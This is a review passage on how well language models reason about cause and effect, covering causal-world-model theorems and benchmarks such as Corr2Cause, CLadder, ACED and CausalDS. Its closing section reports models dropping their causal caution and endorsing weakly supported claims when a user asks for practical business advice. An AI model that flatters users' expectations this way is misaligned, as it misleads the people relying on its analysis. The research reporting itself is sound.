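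In all of those records, D had no influence on E, even indirectly. Lampinen and colleagues then let the network experiment on new systems in which E depended strongly on D. The network found and used this link, earning nearly the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's strategy much better than they matched simpler rules, such as following correlations. In a harder version with ten variables, it also learned to experiment only on the five that a cue marked as relevant, even for combinations of variables it had never seen together.

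They also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict the next word. In each round, one feature of the objects (colour, shape or texture) determined which object earned a reward, and the model could change objects to find out which feature it was. Its prompt contained four worked examples, in which the answer was always one of two features. Chinchilla could solve rounds in which the answer was the third feature, but only when the examples included explanations or reasoning.

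These experiments show that passive training can produce a general method for finding causes. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the results of an experiment are still experimental evidence, not just observations, for someone who only reads about them. The internet is full of descriptions of people trying something, seeing what happens and explaining why, from scientific papers to accounts of fixing a bug.

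The conditions were favourable, however. The systems had only a handful of variables and no feedback loops, and the small networks had exactly the right inputs and controls for them. The records came from an expert that did nearly everything right. Most importantly, the network had to be able to intervene in each new system, because it could not succeed by observing alone. An agent that can run code meets this last condition when it debugs a program, but a chatbot given the kidney-stone table does not, because it can't treat patients.

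### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, assume that an agent makes good decisions and work out what it must have learned to do so.

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that sees part of a situation, makes one decision and receives a payoff. The agent is then told about a change to the situation, such as fixing the value of one variable. Its regret is how far its average payoff falls short of the best possible one. Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent has no regret after any such change to any variable, or any random mixture of changes, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the full causal model of everything that affects the payoff. If the regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss weak causal links.

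The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent switches from one option to another. Suppose one change to the situation makes option 1 the best choice and another makes option 2 the best. An observer can mix the two changes in different proportions to find the mixture at which the agent switches. That point gives information about the probabilities in the environment, and enough of these points reveal the whole causal model.

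Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who assesses patients' risks and moves to a ward where everyone has already had some treatment. She can't experiment on the patients to find out what has changed, so she must know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause their symptoms to judge their risks well. A medical AI that did equally well on every such ward would need the same knowledge.

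The theorem doesn't guarantee that any form of training will produce such an agent. If the training data don't determine the causal structure, an agent can't learn it from them and so can't be robust to every change. Together with the hierarchy theorem, this supports part of the sceptics' case, namely that a system without the right causal knowledge will fail after some change, even if it does very well until then. But the theorem doesn't show that language models lack this knowledge.

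### What a general agent must have learned

The second theorem is about agents that can pursue many different goals in an unchanging environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent that can reliably achieve goals with several steps must have learned to predict what its actions lead to. The more steps it can handle, the more accurate its predictions must be:

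error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

*P* is the true probability that an action leads to a given result, and the error is how far the agent's implied estimate is from *P*. The longest goals have *n* steps, and δ is the agent's failure rate compared with the best possible agent. If *P* is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.11 when *n* is 51 and at most 0.03 when *n* is 501. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one has an error of at most 0.10 when *n* is 501.

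An observer extracts the estimates by offering the agent a choice between two goals. For example, a robot might meet the first goal if a lever works at least 60 times in 100, and the second if the lever works less often. If the robot is competent, its choice shows whether its behaviour fits a lever that works more or less than 60% of the time.

However, Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that optimizes only for the immediate result of its next action can do its task perfectly even if its behaviour contains no information about these probabilities.

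The world model in this theorem is also weaker than a full causal model. An agent might correctly predict that a drug reduces both infection and fever without having learned which causes the other. It doesn't need to know this while the drug is its only tool, but it does once someone cools the patient with ice, because lowering the fever won't cure the infection. An agent therefore needs more causal knowledge to cope with changes to its environment than to pursue new goals in the same one.

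### Do language models meet the assumptions?

Both theorems have the form "if an agent performs this well, it must have learned this much", so they apply to language models only if the models perform well enough.

| Assumption | Theorem | Do language models meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Near-best decisions after any change to any relevant variable | 2024 | Nobody has shown this, and rewording alone can lower scores sharply |
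| The decision does not affect the situation | 2024 | Yes when a model answers a question about a fixed case, but usually not when an agent acts |
| Near-best success at a wide range of goals with many steps | 2025 | Partly in programming, but models fail completely on some tasks |
| The agent can see everything relevant, and the rules never change | 2025 | Roughly in a board game, but not in a hospital or a company |

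Later work relaxes some of these conditions. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites an extension of the 2024 theorem to decisions that do affect the situation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the 2025 theorem to environments that an agent can only partly observe.

The performance requirements are harder to get around. GPT-5, for example, always failed on about a third of METR's two-hour tasks. If the best possible agent could do all of them, GPT-5's failure rate on some goals was 100%, and the formula puts no limit on the error. GPT-5 may still have a world model, though. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 possible actions. These agents also failed completely at some goals, but the researchers could still extract fairly accurate world models from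 them because the agents did well on average.

An agent that met every condition might still not reason about causes the way people do. The theorems show that its behaviour contains the information in a causal or world model, but not that the agent uses that model to plan or could explain it. Researchers use other methods to look for such models inside neural networks.

### What mastery would require

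No theorem rules out causal reasoning in language models or shows that today's models can do it, so researchers have to test the models to find out. A model would need to meet four requirements to count as having mastered causal reasoning.

**Right answers.** A model should correctly answer questions at all three levels of the ladder. For kidney stones, it should give the raw cure rates when asked what happened and the adjusted rates when asked which treatment to choose. This requirement is the easiest to test, but meeting it is the weakest evidence, because the kidney-stone data are a standard example and a model may have seen the solution many times.

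**Robustness to rewording.** The answer should stay the same if a tester replaces the treatments with two brands of fertiliser, invents new names for them or adds irrelevant details. A model that has only memorised the kidney-stone example may fail when the words change. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) found that few studies test how models cope with misleading information. It also found that many studies judge only the final answer, which makes it hard to tell why a model failed.

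**Transfer to new systems.** A model should be able to work out what causes what in a system that nobody has written about. Pearl's prediction that ChatGPT would have to start again with a problem about inoculations is a claim about transfer. A good test would also change the causal structure while keeping the numbers the same, as in the version with blood pressure. A model that has learned "always adjust for the third variable" would pass the original kidney-stone test but fail this one.

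Models can err in two opposite ways when judging whether the data are sufficient to identify a cause. Zhao and colleagues report that GPT models often infer causes where there are none, perhaps because writers mark causes with words like "therefore" but rarely mention that two events are unrelated. Qwen models sometimes fail to name a cause even when the text contains enough evidence for one. A fair test therefore has to mix questions that have an answer with questions that don't, or a model could pass by always answering that the evidence is insufficient.

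People don't fully meet these requirements either. Lampinen and colleagues note that medical researchers still argue about confounding in their own field. Mastery is therefore a matter of degree, and a model could be better than most people at one requirement and worse at another. But a good statistician who saw the kidney-stone numbers without labels would ask what the rows stood for and how the doctors had chosen the treatments before saying which treatment worked better. If nobody knew, she would suggest a randomised trial.

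## Tests that ask models questions about cause and effect

Researchers can test whether language models can reason about causes by asking them questions with known answers. In the spring of 2023, two groups did this within weeks of each other and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

In May, Emre Kıcıman and three colleagues reported in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* that GPT-4 did better than earlier methods at identifying which of two variables causes the other. They used a standard set of 108 pairs, such as altitude and temperature. Earlier methods relied on measurements of the variables, whereas GPT-4 needed only their names. GPT models also beat earlier methods on counterfactual questions. Zhao and colleagues point out that these questions were simple, since each typically describes one event and asks what would have happened without it.

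Zečević and colleagues think language models recite causal facts from text, and they did not accept that high accuracy on the 108 pairs shows causal inference.

In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (June 2023), Jin, Liu and colleagues tested models on variables with names like A, B and C, so there were no facts to recall. Most models did about as well as random guessing.

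### Inferring causes from correlations

Each question in their test, Corr2Cause, describes a closed system of two to six variables. It lists which variables correlate and which are independent, then proposes a causal claim. The model has to say whether the claim must be true. Two small examples show what this takes:

- A and B are independent, but both correlate with C. This can only happen if A and B both cause C, because any other arrangement would make A and B correlate too. The claim "A directly causes C" is therefore valid.
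- A, B and C all correlate, but A and C become independent once B is known. Perhaps A causes B and B causes C, or the chain runs the other way, or B causes both of the others. The claim "A directly causes B" is invalid, because it is true in only one of these three cases.

Jin and colleagues wrote a program that generated more than 200,000 questions from every possible causal structure of this size. They scored models by F1, which combines the share of accepted claims that are valid with the share of valid claims the model accepts. Out of a possible 100, random guessing scored 20, GPT-4 scored 29, and the best of the 17 models scored 33. Only 21% of the claims GPT-4 accepted were valid, compared with 15% of all claims in the test. GPT-4 gave the right answer 65% of the time, but a program that rejected every claim would have been right 85% of the time.

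### A CLadder question from text to answer

In December 2023, Zhijing Jin and another group of colleagues released CLadder, a set of about 10,000 formal questions covering all three levels of the causal ladder. A program writes them. As *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) describes the process, each question starts with a causal graph and a query, an engine calculates the answer, and a template turns everything into English. A question in this style might read:

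> Imagine a world with only the following causes. A revision course affects students' confidence and their exam results. Confidence also affects exam results. Of students who skip the course, 20% are confident, compared with 80% of those who take it. Among students who skip the course, 40% of unconfident students and 80% of confident students pass. Among those who take it, 35% of unconfident students and 65% of confident students pass. If we disregard its effect through confidence, does the course make students more likely to pass?

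A model could answer it as follows:

1. **Draw the graph.** The course affects results directly and also through confidence.
2. **Identify the question.** It asks for the direct effect, which means imagining that students take the course but keep the confidence they would have had without it. This makes it a counterfactual question.
3. **Choose the formula.** Here *c* is a level of confidence, and the sum runs over both levels: direct effect = Σ P(c | no course) × [P(pass | course, c) − P(pass | no course, c)].
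4. **Put in the numbers.** 0.8 × (0.35 − 0.40) + 0.2 × (0.65 − 0.80) = −0.07.
5. **Answer.** No. Without its effect on confidence, the course would lower the pass rate by 7 percentage points.

A model that only compared overall pass rates would get this wrong, because 59% of students pass with the course and 48% without it.

Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, used the CLadder program to generate 9,866 new questions, which they also gave to older models. Guessing would get about 50% right. GPT-3.5 got 55.5%, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 got 71%. GPT-4 was almost perfect on questions about whether an action would raise or lower the chance of something, but got only 64% right on questions about indirect effects.

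### How both findings can be true

Knowing that altitude affects temperature is different from working out a causal structure from a list of correlations, so GPT-4 could be very good at one and poor at the other. *Enhancing Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) has results that separate the two abilities. It gives the scores of GPT-4 Turbo on nine sets of data, on subjects including alcohol, cement and stocks, with different information removed. These are the averages across the nine sets, where 1 is a perfect score:

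| What the model received | Average score |
|---|---|
| Data and knowledge of the variables | 0.69 |
| Knowledge of the variables only | 0.70 |
| Data only | 0.24 |
| Nothing (random guessing) | 0.25 |

On average, the model did just as well without the data, but it did no better than chance when it wasn't told what the variables were. It was relying on what it had learned in training and making almost no use of the data.

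Such knowledge is still useful because it can supply some of the outside information needed to interpret figures like those for the kidney stones. But the sceptics' argument is about causes that nobody has written down, and a high score on well-known pairs is little evidence that a model can identify those.

### Checks for recall

To keep models from relying on memory, CLadder includes one version that replaces ordinary nouns with invented words and another in which the causal links contradict common sense. Clarke and colleagues report that GPT-5.5, in its reasoning mode, got 94.1% right with invented words, 95.2% with contradictory facts and 94.2% on the easiest ordinary questions. Jin's group had also found in 2023 that invented words had almost no effect. Models that were reciting facts should have done worse on both versions, because they would have had to guess about the invented words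 and would have been misled by the contradictions.

These checks can't detect when a model has learned the form of the questions. Jin and colleagues found that models trained on Corr2Cause examples had learned much more about the test's phrasing than about causes. The best trained model scored 94.7 on new questions in the same format but only 55.5 after the researchers reworded the claims. A trained version of GPT-3 fell from 85.5 to 47.0 when they renamed A, B and C as Z, Y and X.

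Another check is to ask about events that are more recent than the training data. Chi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, collected BBC and Guardian articles from the first four months of 2024 and had GPT-3.5 turn them into multiple-choice questions. They called the result CausalProbe 2024. Its harder version includes made-up causes as wrong answers. The table compares it with two older tests, and shows the percentage of right answers:

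| Test | Age of the material | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | Before 2011 | 75.2 | 94.8 | 99.1 |
| e-CARE | Before 2020 | 68.4 | 81.4 | 86.1 |
| CausalProbe, easy | 2024 | 61.6 | 73.2 | 75.8 |
| CausalProbe, hard | 2024 | 56.5 | 67.1 | 69.2 |

Chi and colleagues conclude that the models mostly retrieve causal knowledge and can't deduce anything new. The drop in scores on the new questions is large, but their newness is only one possible reason for it. COPA gives two possible answers to each question, which makes guessing easy. Claude 3 Opus also scored just 86% on e-CARE, whose material had been public for years, so the difficulty of the questions matters as well as their age. And since GPT-3.5 wrote the new questions, some of the official answers may be wrong.

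In another version, a question could have up to four correct answers. GPT-3.5 and Claude often missed some of them but seldom chose a false cause. All four models Chi and colleagues tested predate reasoning models.

### Reasoning models on Corr2Cause

Models became much better at Corr2Cause once researchers told them to follow the steps of the PC algorithm, a standard method for finding causes from correlations. The algorithm starts by assuming that every variable might be linked to every other. It removes the link between any two variables that are independent, or that become independent once others are known. Then it looks for common effects, like C in the first example above, and works out the direction of as many of the remaining links as it can.

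In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) led five models through these steps by asking one question at a time. All five improved, and the results held up when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions.

In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) tested reasoning models with a single prompt that described a whole algorithm and with a separate prompt for each step. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 66 with the single prompt and 84 with separate prompts. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 65 and 80. With separate prompts, 91% of the claims that o3-mini accepted were valid, but it missed 22% of the valid claims.

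This is far above GPT-4's 29, though the comparison isn't quite fair, because GPT-4 had no description of the algorithm. The later models were following a method that people had invented and explained to them. Most statisticians work this way too, but the result doesn't show whether a model would choose the right method without help. The questions also leave out much of what makes real data difficult, since they state every correlation exactly and rule out hidden causes.

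### What a high CLadder score means

Scores on CLadder have risen steadily. These are some of the percentages that Clarke and colleagues measured on their newly generated questions:

| Model | Without reasoning mode | With reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 71.0 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3 | 91.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4 | 93.5 |

A program generates CLadder's questions, so testers can always make new ones that no model has seen. This was meant to prevent contamination, but Clarke and colleagues argue that the program leaves patterns in everything it produces, and that newer models have probably learned them from the many copies of CLadder online.

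Many questions ask whether an action would make an outcome more likely. A model can answer most of these just by comparing the first two percentages in the text and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". To test how well such shortcuts work, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple program that combines the votes of many decision trees. It got 87% right using only surface features, such as the length of the question, some of the percentages and whether certain phrases appeared.

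The researchers also removed information from the questions. The accuracy of five leading models fell by at most 4.2 percentage points when the text no longer described the causal graph. It fell much further when they removed the percentages, but stayed 11 to 21 points above chance. GPT-5.2 always answered one question correctly, but almost always got it wrong after they deleted the word "hard" from "hard-working".

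Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models are most likely exploiting superficial patterns. The models' sensitivity to a single word is hard to reconcile with sound reasoning, but some of the other evidence is less decisive. A reader could guess the graph in the revision-course question from the percentages alone, because they show how confidence varies with the course and how results vary with the course and confidence. Some other questions have the same right answer whatever the percentages are, because the graph shows that one thing can't affect another.

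Several of the scores also fit poorly with the idea that patterns explain everything:

- The June 2023 version of GPT-4 is older than CLadder, so it can't have learned the patterns from CLadder data, yet it got 71%.
- GPT-5.2 gained 15 points from its reasoning mode. Both of its scores come from the same model, so contamination alone doesn't easily explain the gain.
- On counterfactual questions in which every cause works with certainty, the random forest got 49%, no better than guessing, and GPT-5.5 in its reasoning mode got 94%.

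Newer models may well combine learned patterns with real calculation, and a CLadder score doesn't show how much of each they use. At least one clear weakness remains. Some questions ask whether one thing affects another when the two are unrelated and correlate only because the data include a selected group of people. The correct answer is always no. GPT-5.5 got 94.5% of these questions right in its reasoning mode, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol got only 70%.

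Clarke and colleagues then tried *CounterBench* (2025), a set of counterfactual questions with abstract names. Every commercial model scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, no better than chance, while the random forest scored 79%. The researchers take this as a sign that skill at CLadder does not carry over to similar problems.

The result is odd, though, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored less than one percentage point apart, and they differ enormously on almost every other test of reasoning. The prompt asked for a one-word answer, which may have held the models back, although two of them also failed in reasoning mode. The original CounterBench study also used a prompt that led models through drawing the graph and classifying the question. Until someone repeats the test on the newest models with prompts like that, the near-chance scores could reflect how Clarke's group asked the questions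 as much as any inability to answer them.

### Three questions about the same passage

Most causal questions people ask are about a particular situation, unlike formal questions. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of reasoning in *METER* with 4,145 short passages, each with three multiple-choice questions, one for each level of the ladder. For a passage about a car crash, the questions might be what caused it, what would happen if someone now took a certain action, and what would have happened if the brakes had worked.

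To reduce recall, they named each cause and effect to three leading models without showing them the passage. They kept a pair only if all three models saw no causal link, so that the answer had to come from the text. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the questions, and people edited and checked them. The table shows the percentage of right answers when models saw no worked examples:

| | Finding the cause | Predicting the effect of an action | Counterfactual |
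|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.9 | 78.0 | 67.4 |
| GPT-5 | 93.0 | 82.2 | 72.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5 | 81.9 | 73.1 |
| People | 95.8 | 92.8 | 91.0 |

The best models were nearly as good as people at finding a cause but scored 18 points lower than people on counterfactuals. Showing Gemini 3 Pro a few worked examples raised its counterfactual score to 77.5%. GPT-5 beat GPT-4o, which has no reasoning mode, by only about five points at each level. Reasoning has therefore helped much less here than with formal questions.

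The types of error also differed between levels. When Gemini 3 Flash failed to find a cause, it most often chose something true but irrelevant, such as the street where a car was travelling when its brakes failed. About half of its wrong answers to counterfactual questions added something the passage didn't support, another quarter contradicted the passage or the question, and only 7% mixed up cause and effect. The main problem was failing to stick to the situation described. Scores rose by 2.5 to 4.6 points when Li and colleagues pointed out the relevant parts of the text.

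The test probably exaggerates the gap between models and people somewhat. GPT-5 was one of the three models used to select the passages, so the test leaves out every case in which it recognised the causal link straight away, but nobody removed the cases that people found obvious. This selection can't easily explain why the gap is so much wider for counterfactuals, since all three questions are about the same passages.

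Most passages in METER are short and come from Wikipedia or the news. According to Zhao and colleagues, models are accurate when a few sentences describe a simple causal link, but score much lower when they must judge how much each of several causes contributed to an event in a long text. The survey found few tests based on material such as medical records or legal cases, where such judgements matter most.

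The newest model in any of these tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, is older than OpenAI's GPT-6.

### The same judgements from people and models

Some researchers have given people and models the same causal puzzles. In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) used answers that 48 students had given in an earlier experiment. The students learned about two independent causes of one effect. In one story, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each lead to high social mobility. The students then estimated how likely one cause was, given what they knew about the other cause and the effect.

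Suppose a society has high mobility, which could be caused by high urbanisation or low interest in religion. Learning that the society is highly urbanised explains the mobility, so low interest in religion becomes less likely than before. Psychologists call this "explaining away". The students made this inference only weakly. They also tended to think that one cause made the other more likely, even though the causes were independent.

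Of the four models, GPT-4o explained away most strongly, followed by Claude 3 Opus, and both did so more than the students. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro wrongly judged the second cause more likely, rather than less likely, when the first was present.

Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, repeated the comparison with more than 20 models. Most models explained away more strongly than the students and treated the two causes as independent. The researchers also replaced the variables with random strings of characters and added irrelevant sentences. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave almost the same answers in every version. Smaller models' answers varied more, though asking them to think step by step often helped.

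It is tempting to conclude that models now reason about causes better than people do. But the students never learned how strong the causes were or how often the effect happened without them, so there was no single right answer. Suppose that each cause is present half the time, and that the chance of the effect is given by this formula:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m)^k

Here *k* is the number of causes present, *m* is the strength of each cause, and *b* is the chance that something unmentioned produces the effect. The table shows how likely one cause should be once the effect has occurred:

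| Assumption | Other cause absent | Other cause present |
|---|---|---|
| The stated causes always work and nothing else matters (m = 1, b = 0) | 100% | 50% |
| The stated causes are weaker and other things matter (m = 0.5, b = 0.4) | 64% | 55% |

Someone who makes the second assumption should explain away by only 9 percentage points, which is close to the students' average of about 10. Dettki and colleagues found in 2026 that the students allowed for unmentioned causes more than most models did, while some models treated the stated causes as almost the only ones. The students' weak explaining away could therefore be partly reasonable. This doesn't excuse their other mistake, since the researchers had told them that the causes were independent.

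### Whether people are the right standard

Human scores are a useful standard for METER because most people can answer questions about a short passage, and their 91% on counterfactuals shows that the questions are fair. Human scores would be a poor standard for CLadder, because its questions require a university statistics course and a pen and paper, as Dettki and colleagues noted in 2025. Beating the average person on them would show little about a model, so a statistician with enough time would be a better comparison.

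The better answer to the puzzles about two causes depends on whether the listed causes are the only ones. That would be a correct assumption in a logic exam, but a patient's chart might list two possible causes of her fever and leave out several others. A model that treats the chart as complete will be too quick to rule out one illness after finding the other.

People and models with equal error rates can also make different kinds of errors. GPT-5.2 solved a problem about "hard-working" people but failed when the word "hard" was missing, while a student who can solve the first version will still solve the second. Doctors who rely on the same model might also all make the same mistakes about causes, which is unlikely when they judge independently.

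## Tests in which models choose experiments or analyse data

Question sets such as CLadder and Corr2Cause supply every fact a model needs to answer them. Someone investigating a real problem, such as why a greenhouse crop is failing, has to find the facts, which means deciding what to measure or change, choosing a method of analysis that suits the data, and recognising when the data don't support any conclusion about causes. A model could do well on the question sets and still be unable to do any of this.

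Several groups have therefore built tests in which a model investigates an artificial system. The groups know the equations behind the system, so they can calculate the result of any experiment and mark any answer.

### Finding out what sets off a machine

Child psychologists have long used a test of this kind in which a child puts objects on a machine that switches on only for certain ones, called blickets, and has to work out which they are. *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022) describes a virtual version for comparing AI systems with children aged four to six. The machine can follow an OR rule, where any one blicket switches it on, or an AND rule, where it needs all of them at once. Young children learn AND rules readily, but adults tend to assume OR. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which language models had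 the same bias as adults.

In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) let 102 adults and six language models choose their own tests. Two of the four objects mattered. Participants could try any combination and stop whenever they liked, and then had to name the objects that mattered and the rule.

AND rules are harder to discover even for someone without any bias. A player who tests the four objects one at a time will see two of them work under an OR rule, which settles everything. Under an AND rule all four tests fail, and the player still has to try combinations. The table shows how often players got both the objects and the rule right:

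| | OR rule | AND rule | Average tests in successful AND rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 94% | 67% | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% | 10.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 96% | 63% | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 42% | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 100% | 33% | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 75% | 25% | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 46% | 4% | 12.0 |

GPT-5 beat the average adult on AND rules, and the other models did worse. Each model played the same six arrangements four times, so its percentages are less precise than they would be from 24 different arrangements. Samiei and colleagues conclude that even strong models do worse than the best human players, but they define the best players as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them.

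People and models also explored differently. When single objects kept failing, people gradually moved on to pairs, and the best players quickly tried a few well-chosen combinations. GPT-5 partly followed this pattern, but models generally needed more tests than the best human players to rule out the same number of explanations. People also did better when they ran their own tests. Under the AND rule, 69% of them found the right objects, compared with 45% of people who only watched someone else's tests. Samiei and colleagues found no consistent gain of this kind in the models.

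### Testing a guess by trying to break it

In another game from psychology, a player sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and has to discover the hidden rule they follow. The player proposes other triples and learns whether each one fits. Someone who suspects the rule is "even numbers going up by two" might try 8, 10, 12. If the real rule is "any three increasing numbers", that triple also fits, so the player doesn't discover the mistake. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have revealed it, because that triple fits the real rule but not the guess.

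Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, tested eleven models on games like this with various rules. Without extra help, success rates ranged from 6% for a small Qwen model to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every model proposed more triples that fitted its current guess than triples that contradicted it, and models that proposed a larger share of contradicting triples tended to succeed more often. Prompts that told reasoning models to look for opposites or counterexamples raised their average success rate from 42% to 56%.

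Reasoning mode raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 41%, but the model favoured confirming tests even more, with its ratio of contradicting to confirming tests falling from 0.50 to 0.14. Confirming tests can expose a guess that is too broad, but the hidden rules in these games were mostly broad, so wrong guesses were usually too narrow.

### Repairing a greenhouse

Four objects allow only 32 explanations. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) uses far larger systems. In the main part of the benchmark, ACED-Repair, the output of a system such as a hospital ward or a data centre has dropped, and an agent has 15 experiments to find the cause and recommend a fix. The agent can read about 26 signals and set about 25 controls.

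One of the systems is a greenhouse that waters its plants about 12 times a day, when the best rate is 25.6. The wrong rate makes micronutrients unavailable to the plants, which damages their leaves and lowers the yield. The agent knows only that the yield has fallen. A successful investigation could go like this:

1. **Read the report.** It lists every signal and control with its usual level, and describes when the loss began.
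2. **Measure.** The agent records the signals and settings for 400 units as they currently run. Yield correlates with canopy temperature and soil moisture, but only because of a hidden difference between groups of plants that went in at different times. Neither is the cause.
3. **Change one thing.** The agent waters a fresh batch of 400 units more often and leaves everything else alone. The yield rises. Three other treatments would also raise it, by relieving the leaf damage without removing its cause.
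4. **Find the right amount.** At 25.6 waterings a day, the weekly yield rises from about 690 grams per square metre to about 1,040. A fix must achieve at least 90% of the best possible improvement, which here means a yield of about 1,005.
5. **Answer.** The agent recommends the new rate. It also has to explain that dying leaf tissue is a sign of the hidden cause, that canopy temperature and soil moisture are misleading, and that more frequent watering helps.

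Chen and colleagues assign these roles at random, so a model can't rely on knowledge of real greenhouses. This makes it hard for the model to succeed by recalling facts, but it also means the model lacks the background knowledge that real scientists use to narrow their search.

They tested 12 models on 54 systems. GPT-6 Astra both fixed and explained 43% of them, GPT-6.1 Sol 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and every open-weight model stayed below 4%. The scores of the three leaders are averages over three runs, and single runs vary a lot: Sol's results were 43%, 22% and 31%. The next table shows how far investigations got in each model's first run, as a percentage of the 54 systems:

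| | Tested a control that matters on its own | Moved it in the helpful direction | Ran a working fix | Recommended a working fix | Also explained the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 89 | 50 | 50 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 87 | 44 | 50 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 54 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| All 12 models | 55 | 49 | 20 | 20 | 11 |

Agents most often failed because they never tried a fix that worked. Those that did try one then recommended it 95% of the time. Weaker models often failed to test the right control by itself, while the GPT-6 models usually found it but then missed the right amount or a necessary second change. No model fixed more than 6% of the systems in which two causes each explained part of the loss. The models did equally badly when a treatment helped one subgroup and harmed another.

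Part of the difficulty was keeping track of evidence. Agents saw only their latest result and their own notes, though they could run code on all the data they had collected. When Chen and colleagues showed GPT-6 Astra the full history, its score rose from 41% to 56%, but Sol's didn't change.

A simple program fixed 53% of a larger set of 540 systems, compared with 36.5% for Opus 5.5. The program ranked the controls by how strongly they correlated with the outcome, tested the top three in both directions, and then searched for the best amount. Its task was easier in some ways because it kept all its data in memory. It was poor at explaining causes and never fixed a system with two causes or two subgroups.

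In ACED-Query, the other part of the benchmark, each question specifies the effect or decision to investigate. Nine of 17 models got at least 96% of the simplest questions right in at least one set-up. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90% on the harder questions in its best set-up, though it almost never repaired a system. A model can therefore be poor at working out what to investigate even if it does well when given the question.

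### When the data can't give an answer

Agents in ACED-Repair can run another experiment if they have any left, but data analysts often have to work with data that someone else collected. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gives an agent a story about how some variables affect each other, a table of data and a question, and lets it write code. In the harder tasks, several noisy measurements replace some of the important variables. For some questions, the right answer is that the data can't settle the matter.

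One story is about farmers who receive a subsidy for irrigating their fields. Irrigation increases soil erosion, but farmers are more likely to irrigate where water drains easily through the subsoil, and good drainage reduces erosion. The data don't include drainage, so it is a hidden confounder. The agent has to say which variables it must not adjust for when estimating irrigation's average effect on erosion, or that the effect can't be worked out.

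The subsidy only partly solves the problem. It is what statisticians call an instrument, because it changes who irrigates without affecting erosion directly. But comparing high and low subsidies shows only the effect on farmers who irrigate because of the money. Some farmers would irrigate anyway and others never would, and their fields might erode differently. The average effect across all farmers is therefore unknown without a further assumption, such as that irrigation has the same effect on every field.

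Leban and colleagues found that the models' most common reasoning error was to claim, usually because of an instrumental variable, that an effect could be worked out when it couldn't. The models easily read the causal structure from the story. But even those that correctly answered nearly every answerable question declined only about half of the unanswerable ones.

They tested 12 models on a realistic exam of 100 tasks and a hard one of 200. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions, including whether to answer at all, and an overall error score that also counts mistakes in numerical estimates and lists.

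| | Realistic: right decisions | Realistic: error | Hard: right decisions | Hard: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96% | 0.21 | 90% | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 73% | 0.27 | 73% | 0.56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 69% | 0.29 | 85% | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 0.56 | 69% | 1.42 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59% | 0.66 | 47% | 1.59 |

(Fable 5.1 lost marks on the realistic exam because safety filters blocked some of its answers. Leban and colleagues removed stories that triggered these filters before they drew up the hard exam.)

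GPT-6 Astra made the best decisions on both exams but ranked only fourth on overall error in the hard one, because it gave poor ranges for its estimates. All the models were overconfident about their estimates. Their 95% ranges missed the true value too often, and in three-quarters of the misses the range was centred near the true value but was too narrow.

### Caution disappears when the user wants advice

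CausalDS gives agents instructions for declining a question. A manager who asks a chatbot for advice is less likely to mention that it can decline.

Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models six short business cases in which the evidence was too weak to show cause and effect. In one case, employees wrote reports 40% faster after their firm adopted AI, but the firm had also improved its procedures. For each case, one prompt asked the model to examine the data academically "from the perspective of causal relationships", and another asked for practical management advice. A response counted as cautious if it named a specific problem with the evidence, such as a confounder.

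| | Academic prompt | Practical prompt | Practical prompt, after a request to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 17% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 7% | 73% |

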